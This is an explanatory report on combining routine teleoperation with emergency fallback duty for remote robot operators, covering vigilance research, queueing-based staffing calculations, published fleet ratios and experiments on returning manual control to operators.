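# Combining routine teleoperation with emergency fallback duty in remote robot operations

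## What a fallback operator does, and why waiting is a problem

In remote robot operations, robots do most of their work unaided, and people at a distance hold fallback duty, meaning they are available to take over or help when a robot's autonomy fails. Robotaxis, driverless lorries, pavement delivery robots and shelf-stocking arms can all run this way. As the autonomy improves, operators wait more and handle the controls less, and long waits are bad for attention and probably for skill. One possible remedy is a blended job, in which the same person holds fallback duty and also does planned hands-on remote work. Whether this works depends on what the operator is waiting for and which abilities the waiting weakens.

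### An hour on shift

In a hypothetical hour, an operator monitors a dozen delivery robots. Nine minutes in, one stops at a pile of bin bags and sends a proposed route around them for approval. She checks the camera image and approves the route, which takes twenty seconds. At half past, she notices that another robot has been facing a hedge for some time, although its status light is green. She spends a minute working out that its position estimate is wrong, then resets it. Near the end of the hour, a third robot wedges a wheel against a kerb, and she spends two minutes backing it off by remote control. She spends less than four minutes of the hour handling problems and the rest waiting.

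Approving the route was remote assistance, which means giving a robot advice or a decision while it keeps control of its own movements. When the operator backed the robot off the kerb, she was using teleoperation, directly controlling its movements from a distance. The moment when control passed to her was a takeover. In between, she was monitoring, which means watching robots that work by themselves to notice when one needs help.

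Real jobs mix these differently. In early 2026, seven driverless-vehicle companies answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes lorry specialists who work 12-hour shifts and can only advise, not steer or brake. Tesla allows direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, according to Steakley's letter. At Waymo, according to McNamara's letter, an exchange with a vehicle typically lasts seconds, after which the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next one. None of the seven letters gives the share of a shift that staff spend waiting, so the hour described above is invented.

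Outside road vehicles, manual control matters more. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, which quotes the news site Rest of World, describes staff in Manila who monitor shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo. When a robot drops a can, one of them puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover the can. Slashdot's item on the same report states that they intervene about 4% of the time.

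### Failures the operator must notice, and failures the robot announces

The robot's software detected a problem at the bin bags and sent the operator a request. It detected no problem at the hedge, so the robot would have stood there until somebody checked on it.

In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) distinguish between remote assistance requested by the vehicle and assistance prompted by the operator's own monitoring. They prefer assistance on request. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) describe both arrangements in robot fleets. Operators either monitor camera feeds continuously or work under management by exception, where an alert brings them to a robot.

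The companies mostly present their jobs as the announced kind. McNamara writes that Waymo's agents do not watch vehicles to spot when one needs help. According to Steakley, Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will. The Zoox job is harder to classify. Nalevanko's letter describes staff who monitor the fleet but are out of the loop until a request arrives, and it is unclear whether Zoox expects them to catch a failure that the vehicle's software has missed.

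An operator who must notice a failure has to detect it, assess the robot's surroundings, work out the cause and act. An alarm removes only the first step. A laboratory result about missed signals therefore applies directly to someone watching camera feeds, but much less to someone waiting for an alarm. A simulator study in which people take over after an alarm does not show whether they would have noticed the problem without it.

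The difference can even reverse the verdict on a blended job. Suppose the operator spends her quiet minutes sorting parcels with a remote arm. Her eyes are off the other robots, which is a plain loss if she is supposed to catch the one at the hedge. If every failure comes with a chime, the same parcels may cost very little. (Experiments on monitoring while busy bear on the first case far more than the second.)

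No robot reports every problem, though. If the software wrongly rates a path as safe, it will not send a request. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, recount an aviation example, the loss of an Eastern Airlines L-1011. Its crew were absorbed by a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was slowly descending.

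The consequences of a late response also vary. Interiano writes that if nobody answers an Aurora lorry, it carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A slow operator there mainly causes delay. A robot that blocks a hospital corridor whenever it stops has no similarly safe way to wait for help.

### What waiting wears away

The best-documented harm of waiting is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of it in 1948. In his best-known task, people watched a clock-like dial for an occasional double step of the pointer. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe the decline he found as robust after the first half hour. Timing varies with the task, but *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task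 Detection* reports that the decrement typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say its causes are still disputed after more than 75 years.

Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect on the decrement, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a Mackworth clock while also pressing a button for occasional light flashes. Without interruptions, they missed more clock signals and answered the flashes more slowly as the session went on. A 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. The flashes are the closest equivalent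 in this literature to an announced failure, so an operator waiting for a chime would probably also slow down over time, though that is a milder problem than missing the event.

Rare signals are also easier to miss. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target between 2% and 36%, people detected a larger share of the targets when targets were more common. People may therefore be more likely to miss a robot's failures if it fails less often. It is uncertain how far this result applies to fleets, because the classic curves come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, and a good fleet may produce far fewer failures than that, in scenes much more complex than a dial. Klein and Feltmate themselves urge caution in generalising from laboratory tasks to real situations that don't match them.

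Set against this, the companies' rules against distraction look incomplete. Aurora limits irrelevant conversation and personal devices in the workspace. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, keeps phones out of reach, restricts workstations to job-essential tools and gives a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, according to DuPuis's letter for the company. These rules take away competing attractions and leave the monotony where it was. For pure watching, 75 minutes is also well past the point at which Mackworth's observers had declined. (May's staff approve and suggest driving choices, so the comparison is a loose one.)

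An operator with no phone can still be distracted by mind wandering, the drift of thought to matters unrelated to the task. Automation seems to make this more likely. In a flight-simulator study by Casner and Schooler, described in a 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues, experimenters asked pilots at set moments during the approach to landing what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more when the level of automation was higher and they had nothing to do. They did not use the spare time to plan the flight ahead, which is what designers of automation tend to hope for.

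*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) examined whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a more reliable machine, as they might if trust made them less attentive. Sixteen people supervised an obstacle-avoiding autopilot for 45 minutes at each of two levels of reliability. Reliability did not affect how often their minds wandered. The sample was small, but the result suggests that warning operators about an unreliable robot would not by itself hold their attention. Interest may help more, since Lupiáñez and colleagues cite recent laboratory studies in which raising motivation and interest slowed both the increase in mind wandering and the decline in performance.

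Waiting also reduces an operator's situation awareness, which is their knowledge of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will probably happen next. The 2017 review reports that Endsley and Rodgers found that air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft, even though their displays showed the relevant information.

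A pooled agent at Waymo who answers one vehicle and then another was following neither beforehand, so she has to build situation awareness from nothing at every request. "Loss" of situation awareness is therefore a slightly odd description of her problem. Keeping her alert during the wait may help her begin promptly, but she still won't know what has been happening around a vehicle she has never looked at.

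Skills can also fade without practice. The evidence for this is thinner, but the details matter most for job design. *I think, therefore I hit*, a study of brain activity and performance in complex cognitive tasks, states that people usually retain motor skills for years, while cognitive skills degrade much more quickly and need constant refreshing. This claim is background from earlier work, not a result of the study. If it holds for robot operators, regular driving practice would go to the skill that lasts longest. However, the 2017 review lists loss of manual skill among the known effects of working with automation. Teleoperation is also not purely motor, since the operator must judge distance through a camera and allow for delay.

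The company letters show that some of these skills are rarely used. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a lane on a fast road, but McNamara writes that nobody has ever used it outside training. The more common work changes too. Wempe writes that at Motional, another robotaxi company, unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%, after the vehicles improved at changing lanes and avoiding things. These percentages don't show how many such cases staff now handle, but the type of case that once gave them most of their practice is now a small part of what reaches them.

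### Three aims, three designs

A blended job may be meant to keep the operator alert, maintain her manual skill, or maintain her ability to diagnose a fault. There is little reason to expect one activity to do all three, though people tend to speak of "keeping operators engaged" as if it would.

An operator who drives a healthy robot down an empty corridor for ten minutes in every hour gets practice at controlling it, and the change of activity may well restore her attention. She learns nothing about faults, because nothing is wrong with the robot. Finding the causes of past failures from recordings would exercise her diagnosis but give her no practice at control. Mackworth's telephone call helped only with alertness. A trial that reports faster responses after some hands-on work has likewise shown a benefit only for alertness. It would need to measure control separately by how accurately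 she controls the robot, and diagnosis by how often she names the right cause.

Whether to spend money on manual skill or diagnosis depends on the fallback duty. Where staff can only advise, as at Aurora, diagnostic skill is very useful and manual skill has almost no use. For the joystick operators in Manila, diagnosis is not enough, because they also have to put a dropped can back on the shelf.

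Employers can add hands-on work to the job in three ways. They can use adaptive automation, which passes tasks between machine and person during work, to hand control of a working robot back to the operator at intervals. These handovers can follow a schedule or a measured trigger such as falling vigilance. Employers can also fill the gaps between emergencies with necessary routine remote tasks. Or they can rotate operators through data collection, where they teleoperate robots to record demonstrations that developers use to train a robot on a task. The Manila job already combines fallback duty with some kind of robot training, since Slashdot notes that the workers are also training the AI systems meant to replace them.

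All three take up time that the operator needs to keep free for fallback calls. While she drives one robot she cannot promptly help another, so hands-on work means fewer robots per operator, slower answers or a heavier workload. A cheaper way to reduce idleness is to give her more robots to cover. If the 4% in Manila is a share of clock time, one robot would occupy a person for about two and a half minutes an hour, and ten robots for 24 minutes. All of that would be practice on real failures, which she would not get from driving a robot down an empty corridor. But failures come at unpredictable times and two robots may need her at once, so some of the waiting that dulls her is also spare capacity she needs to answer the second call. Some fleets also already have many vehicles per person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles.

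## Working out how much hands-on time a team can afford

A team on standby to help stopped robots can spend only part of that time on hands-on work before the robots wait too long. How much depends on how often the robots need help, how long each case takes, and how long a stopped robot can reasonably wait. A manager can measure the first two from logs but has to choose the third. The arithmetic connecting them comes from telephone exchanges, and call centres still use it to decide how many people should answer the phones.

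Take an invented fleet of 200 delivery robots, each of which needs help once in 10 hours, for 3 minutes. The robots announce their own failures, so nobody has to watch them. (Fleets that somebody has to watch need far more people.)

### Counting requests and timing them

The operators of this fleet receive 20 requests an hour (200 ÷ 10), and each request takes 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours, to handle. The offered load, which is requests per hour multiplied by hours of handling per request, is therefore 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the fleet keeps one operator busy on average. Suppose four operators are free for fallback duty, meaning that each can take a request at once unless she is already handling another. Their utilisation, the share of their time spent on requests, is then 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

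It is easy to misjudge how many requests for help a team will receive. In a 2003 review of research on telephone call centres, Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum describe managers who forecast calls separately for each half-hour or hour because the rate changes so much over a day. A delivery fleet with a lunchtime rush needs similar forecasts, since a daily average would understate the load at noon. The review also separates calls that settle a customer's problem from calls that lead to more work. If a robot gets stuck again two minutes after a hasty fix, that should count as a second request.

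Handling time should run from the moment the operator picks up a request until she could take another. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich split the work of handling a robot into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. They argue that thinking usually takes more effort than working the controls. A log of joystick movements alone will therefore underestimate handling time, probably most for pooled operators who have never seen the robot before.

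This team needs more spare capacity than a call centre because a stopped robot may be blocking a crossing, while a caller on hold is only annoyed. At 25% utilisation, the team would look badly overstaffed to a call-centre manager. Gans and colleagues describe a fairly large call centre that ran at about 80% in its busiest period, and they call that relatively low.

### Fan-out gives a ceiling

Robotics researchers often start from fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich define it as

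$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{interaction effort} + \text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction effort}}$$

Interaction effort is roughly the time a person spends dealing with a robot. Neglect time is how long the robot then keeps working acceptably without attention. A teleoperated robot has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1. A robot in the example works for 600 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, so its fan-out is (600 + 3) ÷ 3 = 201.

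So in principle one person could run the whole fleet, but she would be busy every minute, and each robot would have to fail just as she finished helping the last. Real failures come at irregular times. When the offered load equals the number of operators, the queue has no stable length and tends to grow, because operators cannot save idle minutes for later. Fan-out is useful as an upper limit, but a manager who staffs to it leaves operators no time for other work and cannot expect them to respond promptly.

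The inputs, neglect time and interaction effort, also aren't fixed. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often step in before a robot has detected a problem, for example when they can see it wandering into a dead end, and that they step in sooner if they don't trust it. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time its operator thinks it can. They report that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people handle, and that their own model did better in a study. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, since the operator has more robots to choose between and more situations to take in.

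### How long a robot waits for help

The Erlang C formula gives the share of requests that arrive when every free operator is busy. With *R* for the offered load and *N* for the number of free operators, it is

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-R/N}}{\displaystyle\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\frac{R^m}{m!}+\dfrac{R^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-R/N}}$$

In the example *R* is 1. With four free operators, the top line is 1/24 × 4/3, or 0.056. The sum in the bottom line is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6, or 2.667, and adding the top line to it gives 2.722 before rounding. Dividing 0.056 by 2.722 gives 0.020, so about 2% of requests have to wait.

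The mean wait over all requests is *C* × *S* ÷ (*N* − *R*), where *S* is the average handling time. For four operators that is 0.020 × 180 ÷ 3, or about 1.2 seconds. The share of requests that wait longer than a time *T* is $C e^{-(N-R)T/S}$.

| Free operators | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 2% | 1 second | 1% |
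| 3 | 33% | 9% | 8 seconds | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 60 seconds | 28% |

Waits grow much faster than utilisation. Going from four free operators to two doubles their utilisation but makes the mean wait about fifty times as long.

Once a manager sets a response target, the table shows how many operators must be free. The fleet needs four if no more than 5% of requests may wait over 30 seconds, but only three if the target is a mean wait under 10 seconds. The mean is a weaker target because it includes the many robots that did not wait at all. With three operators, the robots that do have to wait are stopped for 90 seconds on average. The choice of target should depend on how a stopped robot affects the people around it.

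Erlang C holds only under strict conditions, which Gans and colleagues list. Requests must arrive independently and at a constant average rate. Handling times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones, and must not depend on how busy the team is. Operators must answer in order of arrival, nobody may give up waiting or try again, and the system must settle quickly into a steady state. Gans and colleagues call the model an oversimplification for many applications, although they show hourly data from a small call centre in which waits rose with utilisation much as the formula predicts. The model gives a reasonable first estimate for a fleet on an ordinary day. It fits slightly less well when an urgent robot jumps the queue, and it does not apply during a power cut.

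The table also depends on all four operators sharing all 200 robots. If each operator handles only her own 50, she is still busy a quarter of the time, but 25% of requests now wait and the mean wait is 60 seconds, because a robot can be stuck behind one busy operator while the other three are free. Two teams with the same published ratio of robots to operators can therefore give very different service.

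Pooling also reduces the time operators spend idle. Merging two such fleets raises the offered load to 2, but five free operators can meet the 30-second target instead of eight, and they are busy 40% of the time. A bigger pool is therefore an alternative to the blended job for reducing idleness, though each operator knows any given site less well. More reliable robots increase idleness. If the original 200 failed half as often, the load would fall to 0.5, but the team could shrink only from four to three, and each operator would be idle for 83% of the shift, up from 75%.

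### Using the spare time

With four free operators and an offered load of 1, three hours of operator time are left over in every hour. Whether the team can use those hours for hands-on work depends on how quickly operators can leave that work.

If all the routine work is interruptible, meaning an operator can safely drop it within seconds, all four operators can do it and still count as free, so the fleet keeps its 50 robots per operator. Robots wait longer for help, though, because operators must first put the work down. If that takes 15 seconds, the average wait rises from about one second to about 17, and the fleet still meets the 30-second target. If it takes 40 seconds, nearly every request misses the target, and hiring more people won't help unless some of them stay out of the routine work.

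Each operator in this arrangement gets about 44 minutes of hands-on work an hour, with five interruptions, so the work comes in stretches of about nine minutes. That may suit sorting parcels but would work poorly for tasks with a long set-up.

Locked work is different, because the operator has to finish it or make it safe before she can leave. While she does it she is not free, and the formula should not count her. If two people are always in locked work, the fleet needs six on shift to keep four free, and robots per operator falls from 50 to 33. If the manager starts locked work without hiring anyone, the ratio stays at 50 but only two people are free, and a third of requests wait. A manager who looks only at robots per operator would see no change. (The operators in locked work do come back eventually, so this slightly overstates the delay.)

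Allowing for two people in locked work at all times is generous, though, since it gives each of six operators 2 hours 40 minutes of it in an eight-hour shift. Allowing for one would require a team of five, or 40 robots per operator, and would still give everyone about an hour and a half per shift. If the purpose is to keep up a skill, the manager should decide how much practice the skill needs and calculate the team size from that.

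When requests drop, a team can do some locked work and still meet its waiting-time target. If the fleet makes half as many requests at night, three free operators are enough to meet the target, so the fourth can do locked work until morning. This is another reason to count requests by the hour.

These team sizes count only people at their consoles. Gans and colleagues note that call centres schedule extra staff to cover breaks, training, meetings and absence. Under May Mobility's rule of a 10-minute break per 75 minutes worked, keeping four people at the consoles takes about four and a half people on shift, which lowers the fleet's ratio from 50 robots per operator at a console to 44 per operator on shift.

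Each operator can cover far fewer vehicles when the routine work is continuous driving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled remotely driven lorries, where one driver can serve more than one lorry only because there are gaps between trips. Losses from waiting climbed steeply once there were fewer than 0.6 operators per vehicle, or more than about 1.7 vehicles per operator. A company that fills its operators' quiet hours with remote lorry driving should plan for that ratio during those hours, rather than the 50 delivery robots per operator it can otherwise use.

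### What a hands-on hour costs

A simple account of the money is

$$\text{net cost per hands-on hour} = \text{added wages} + \text{robot time} - \text{value of the output}$$

This calculation includes only the wages that hands-on work adds. An operator who does interruptible work while on call is already being paid, so that work adds no wages. If two extra people are brought in so that two colleagues can do locked work, each hands-on hour adds one full hourly wage.

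Say an operator costs $20 an hour, a robot costs $6 an hour, and an hour of routine work is worth $15. All three figures are invented. Locked work then has a net cost of 20 + 6 − 15 = $11 an hour, and interruptible work makes a profit of 15 − 6 = $9 an hour. If constant interruptions halve the output, that profit drops to $1.50.

Hands-on work must be valued by what it adds beyond what would have happened anyway. When an operator takes control of a healthy robot for practice, she adds no output, because the robot would have made the delivery without her, and the delivery may be a little late. A routine remote task is worth what the employer would otherwise pay someone to do it. The value of a demonstration depends on the going price of training data.

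Slower responses also waste robot time, but surprisingly little. With two free operators instead of four, the 20 robots that need help each hour each wait about 59 seconds longer. That is about 20 minutes of robot time, worth $2 at the invented price, and avoiding it takes two more operators at $40. On robot time alone, the company should let the robots wait. The extra operators are worth having only if a stopped robot does harm beyond its own lost work, such as blocking a wheelchair user or losing a customer. The response target has to account for those harms because the formula leaves them out.

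Wages also affect how much hands-on time a team can afford. The shelf-stocking operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot, or roughly $1.50 to $2 an hour for a 160-hour month. At that rate, two extra operators cost little, and the robot's time could easily cost more.

### Checking published ratios

Published staffing figures tempt a manager to copy them. Most leave out something the calculation needs.

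*AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, a Holistic News article citing Rest of World, reports that one operator supervises up to 50 of the start-up Telexistence's robots in Tokyo at once, and that the robots work autonomously 96% of the time. If the other 4% is literally a share of robot time, 50 robots would need an average of 50 × 0.04 = 2 operators working at once, which one person cannot do. At least one of the figures must mean something else.

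The 4% may be a share of tasks. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* describes it as how often the machines falter, which could easily refer to attempts at placing an item on a shelf. If a robot makes 40 attempts an hour (a guess), 50 robots would produce 80 failures an hour. Handling them would take 44% of one operator's time at 20 seconds each, but would need four people at 3 minutes each. The load then depends almost entirely on handling time, which none of these accounts gives. The percentage itself is also in some doubt, because South China Morning Post carried an earlier claim by Telexistence that the robots work without human help 98% of the time. Even at that rate, one operator covering 50 robots would have an offered load of exactly 1, which leaves no slack.

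Or perhaps 50 is a peak that few operators reach. Around 60 people do this work, and Human Progress quotes Rest of World as saying that the robots are in over 300 shops and are monitored round the clock. Sixty people on 40-hour weeks can keep about 14 on duty at any time. If each shop has one robot and all of them run continuously, each operator has about 21 robots. Handling 4% of robot time would then occupy 12 operators, so the staff would be busy about 84% of the time. These assumptions are rough, but operators who are that busy don't need a blended job to keep them from being idle. How busy an operator is depends on the number of robots per operator as well as the 4%.

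Waymo had about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent across the whole fleet. Robots per operator should count only the robots in service. Waymo also reports over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Across 3,000 vehicles, that averages only 8 mph, so many of them are probably parked or charging at any given time. If a car on duty averages 15 mph (another guess), about 1,600 are working at once and the ratio is about 23. The 70 agents also include the Event Response Team, which handles more complex jobs such as coordinating with emergency services after a collision.

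You can't tell from the ratio how much time agents spend waiting. The fleet covers about 340 miles every hour for each agent on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds, agents are busy a quarter of the time when requests come once every 11 miles, but only about a minute and a half per hour when they come once every 110 miles. Both rates are consistent with everything Waymo has published about its staffing.

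*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The report treats this as a question of honesty about autonomy, but it also affects job design. Without the request rate, no outsider can calculate the offered load at any of the seven, and copying their ratios is guesswork, so an employer has to count its own requests.

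The Markey report also cites a finding by US National Transportation Safety Board investigators that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A fast wrong answer would still score well in every column of the waiting table, so a manager should track errors as well as waits, particularly if operators are hurrying back to routine work.

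### Robots that somebody has to watch

The calculations so far apply to robots that signal when they need help. If operators have to notice failures themselves, the limit is the number of robots a person can follow at once, which is much lower.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control (2025)* tested this limit separately. Twenty-four people each monitored between three and nine simulated automated vehicles on streets modelled on Coventry, England, and identified those that might need manual intervention. When they spotted a problem, they passed the vehicle to a separate remote operator. The study separated monitoring from direct control because earlier studies had mixed the two and produced estimates ranging from two to twelve vehicles per person.

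Situation awareness was highest with five vehicles, and monitoring was best overall with five to seven. People could cope with nine for a while without much loss. With only three, they tended to micromanage. They often misjudged which situations needed manual intervention and handed vehicles over unnecessarily.

If each person watches five to seven robots, the 200-robot fleet would need 29 to 40 people just for monitoring. Four operators could still answer the requests, but they would be a small part of the staff. Five to seven is probably optimistic for a job that includes takeovers, because a monitor who takes over one robot can't watch the others. Hands-on work causes the same problem, even when it is easy to interrupt, so a manager should staff it like locked work and have someone else watch the monitor's robots in the meantime.

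The result with three vehicles also complicates the calculation, because needless handovers are requests and add to the offered load. If underloaded monitors produce more of them, a manager who responds by adding monitors, leaving each with fewer vehicles, could make the problem worse. The study was a small simulation with road vehicles, so the exact numbers may not carry over to slow delivery robots or shelf-stocking arms, but the request rate probably depends partly on how bored the staff are in those settings too.

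### When many robots fail at once

Erlang C is valid only if failures are independent, and many are not. Snow, a network fault or a street closed for a parade can stop a large part of a fleet within a minute.

If the 20 requests an hour in the example arrive as two batches of ten, the offered load is still 1 and the four free operators are still busy 25% of the time, so a manager couldn't detect the problem from either figure. But when a batch arrives, at best four robots get help immediately and six have to wait. The share of requests that wait rises from 2% to at least 60%, and the mean wait rises from about a second to over a minute and a half.

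Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out the mathematics of staffing remote support centres when requests arrive in batches. In their main case, a vehicle in difficulty deliberately sends several simulated versions of what might happen next, and a group of operators answers them all at once so that the vehicle has advice ready for each. The analysis also applies to other causes of bunching, such as vehicles that travel close together. They point out that with batches a manager has to choose between having somebody free to start on part of the batch at once and having enough people free for all of it, which takes many more staff. These two targets are the same when requests come singly. Using 2018 data on driverless vehicles, they still found remote support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

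A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog, and in some cases the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over, then returned them to their depots in waves.

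The total work may not have been large. If one in ten of those 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, the day's requests would have taken less than six hours of operator time. Seventy agents, the number Waymo reported two months later, could do that much work in five minutes. Waymo hasn't said how many requests there were or how long they took, so these figures only give a sense of scale, but they suggest that a team with plenty of capacity on average can still be overwhelmed when many requests arrive at once.

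Each car may also have become harder to handle as the streets filled. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. Handling requests in the order they arrived would then be a bad rule. More agents working separately would not necessarily have helped either, since somebody has to set the order.

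Philip Koopman, a driverless-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power cut looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage highlights the need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote assistance. Waymo's remedies include giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That reduces the number of requests in the next power cut and is probably a better fix for this kind of surge than keeping many agents on standby, but it doesn't help with surges that nobody has anticipated.

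A blended team has an advantage when many robots need help at once. Suppose a flood stops 40 of the 200 robots, and they need 120 minutes of operator time in total. With four operators on duty, one of whom is busy on average with ordinary requests, the backlog takes about 40 minutes to clear. Clearing it in ten minutes would take about 13 people. The company couldn't justify paying 13 people to wait all day for an offered load of 1, but it might well employ nine people for routine remote work or data collection that is worth doing anyway. If those nine have fallback training and can leave what they are doing, they can serve as a reserve, and the only added cost on most days is keeping their training current.

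The company would then have 15 robots per operator. Comparing that with 50 is unfair, because nine of the 13 operators earn their wages through other work. A blended team should report its fallback and hands-on hours separately. Otherwise, its managers will be under pressure to cut the reserve to improve the ratio.

A reserve like this can also fail when the company needs it. If the nine are in locked work, they will arrive late. If their routine work is busy at the same time, as remote picking might be before Christmas, somebody will be reluctant to release them. Staff who haven't handled a stuck robot for months will also take longer than 3 minutes on each one, so the company has to give them a regular share of ordinary requests for the calculation to hold.

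## Handing control back to the operator at intervals

Fallback operators can stay in practice by controlling the robot manually for part of the shift. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of automated industrial plants, proposed a similar measure in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Operators who rarely do this get worse at it, she argued, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually gone wrong. If that idea seemed laughable, she added, the employer would have to provide practice on a simulator.

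In a robot fleet, the employer would switch off part of a properly functioning robot's autonomy for a few minutes and have the operator do the work. The employer would do this for its effect on the operator, who might keep a skill she would otherwise lose, or might notice more failures once the robot is working by itself again. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with skill, but most later experiments have measured how well operators notice failures.

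Hands-on control may make people better at monitoring later because it teaches them how a system normally responds. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), Kessel and Wickens had people either steer a simulated system or watch an autopilot steer it. The system's response to its controls changed from time to time, and the people steering detected these changes better than the people watching. People who switched from steering to watching also did better than people who had only watched. A person at the controls can compare what she asked for with what happened. Remote operators probably benefit less from steering, because a late response may be caused by a fault in the robot or just a slow network connection.

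### A ten-minute return in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual work helps people monitor automation afterwards. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight task. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while software managed the engine status display, and they had to spot the software's failures.

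*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar gauge task that shows what such failures can look like. A pointer drifted off centre 16 times in ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, the green light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. These failures were silent, as when the delivery robot faces a hedge with its status light green.

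In the 1996 experiment, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then gave it back to the software. This was called model-based allocation, but it followed a fixed schedule. In another group, participants got the task back only if their monitoring up to that point had fallen short of a set standard. In the control groups, the software handled the engine task throughout.

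During the first 40 minutes of automation, people in every group were unlikely to notice its failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, both the scheduled group and the performance-triggered group caught significantly more of them when the automation resumed. The last session ended after another 40 minutes of automation, so the experiment supports a benefit over that period but can't show whether it would have lasted for a whole shift.

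The ten minutes could have helped in two ways. Participants may have learned how the engine display behaves, as Kessel and Wickens would predict, or the change of activity may have refreshed them. Comparison with the control groups doesn't show which explanation is right, because those groups did nothing different at the halfway point. Mackworth's telephone call and half-hour break also restored attention, and neither gave his observers any practice with the clock. If a change of activity is enough, an employer can give operators a proper break instead of handing control back to them.

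The participants were also busy with tracking and fuel, which is probably why they missed engine failures. A fallback operator in a quiet hour is more likely to miss things because she is bored, so a manual period might help her either more or less than it helped them.

### Attempts to repeat the benefit

Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tried shorter and more frequent returns to manual control. Fifty-four students took part in four 25-minute sessions in a similar simulator. Half got the monitoring task back for five minutes at a time, after about 20 minutes of automation. They found more malfunctions and responded faster while doing the task by hand. But Jones found no "adaptive recovery", meaning the improvement did not last after the software took over again.

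This is a serious problem for the design. As expected, people catch more faults when they do the task themselves, but an employer gains little from five good minutes if the next 20 are as bad as before. Both experiments returned control for about a fifth of the time (10 minutes in 50, or 5 in 25), so the total amount of practice doesn't explain the difference. Five minutes may be too short to have a lasting effect. The 1996 result may also be less dependable than its fame suggests. Jones divided each half of the sample between three levels of software reliability, with only nine students at each, and so could have missed a modest carry-over.

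Evidence from eye movements is slightly more encouraging. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues gave people three tasks to manage at once for 90 minutes, with software handling one of them. When the software was perfectly reliable and handled its task throughout, people looked at that task less and less. Planned manual sessions greatly reduced this decline. This doesn't contradict Jones, because people can look at a display without noticing that anything is wrong with it.

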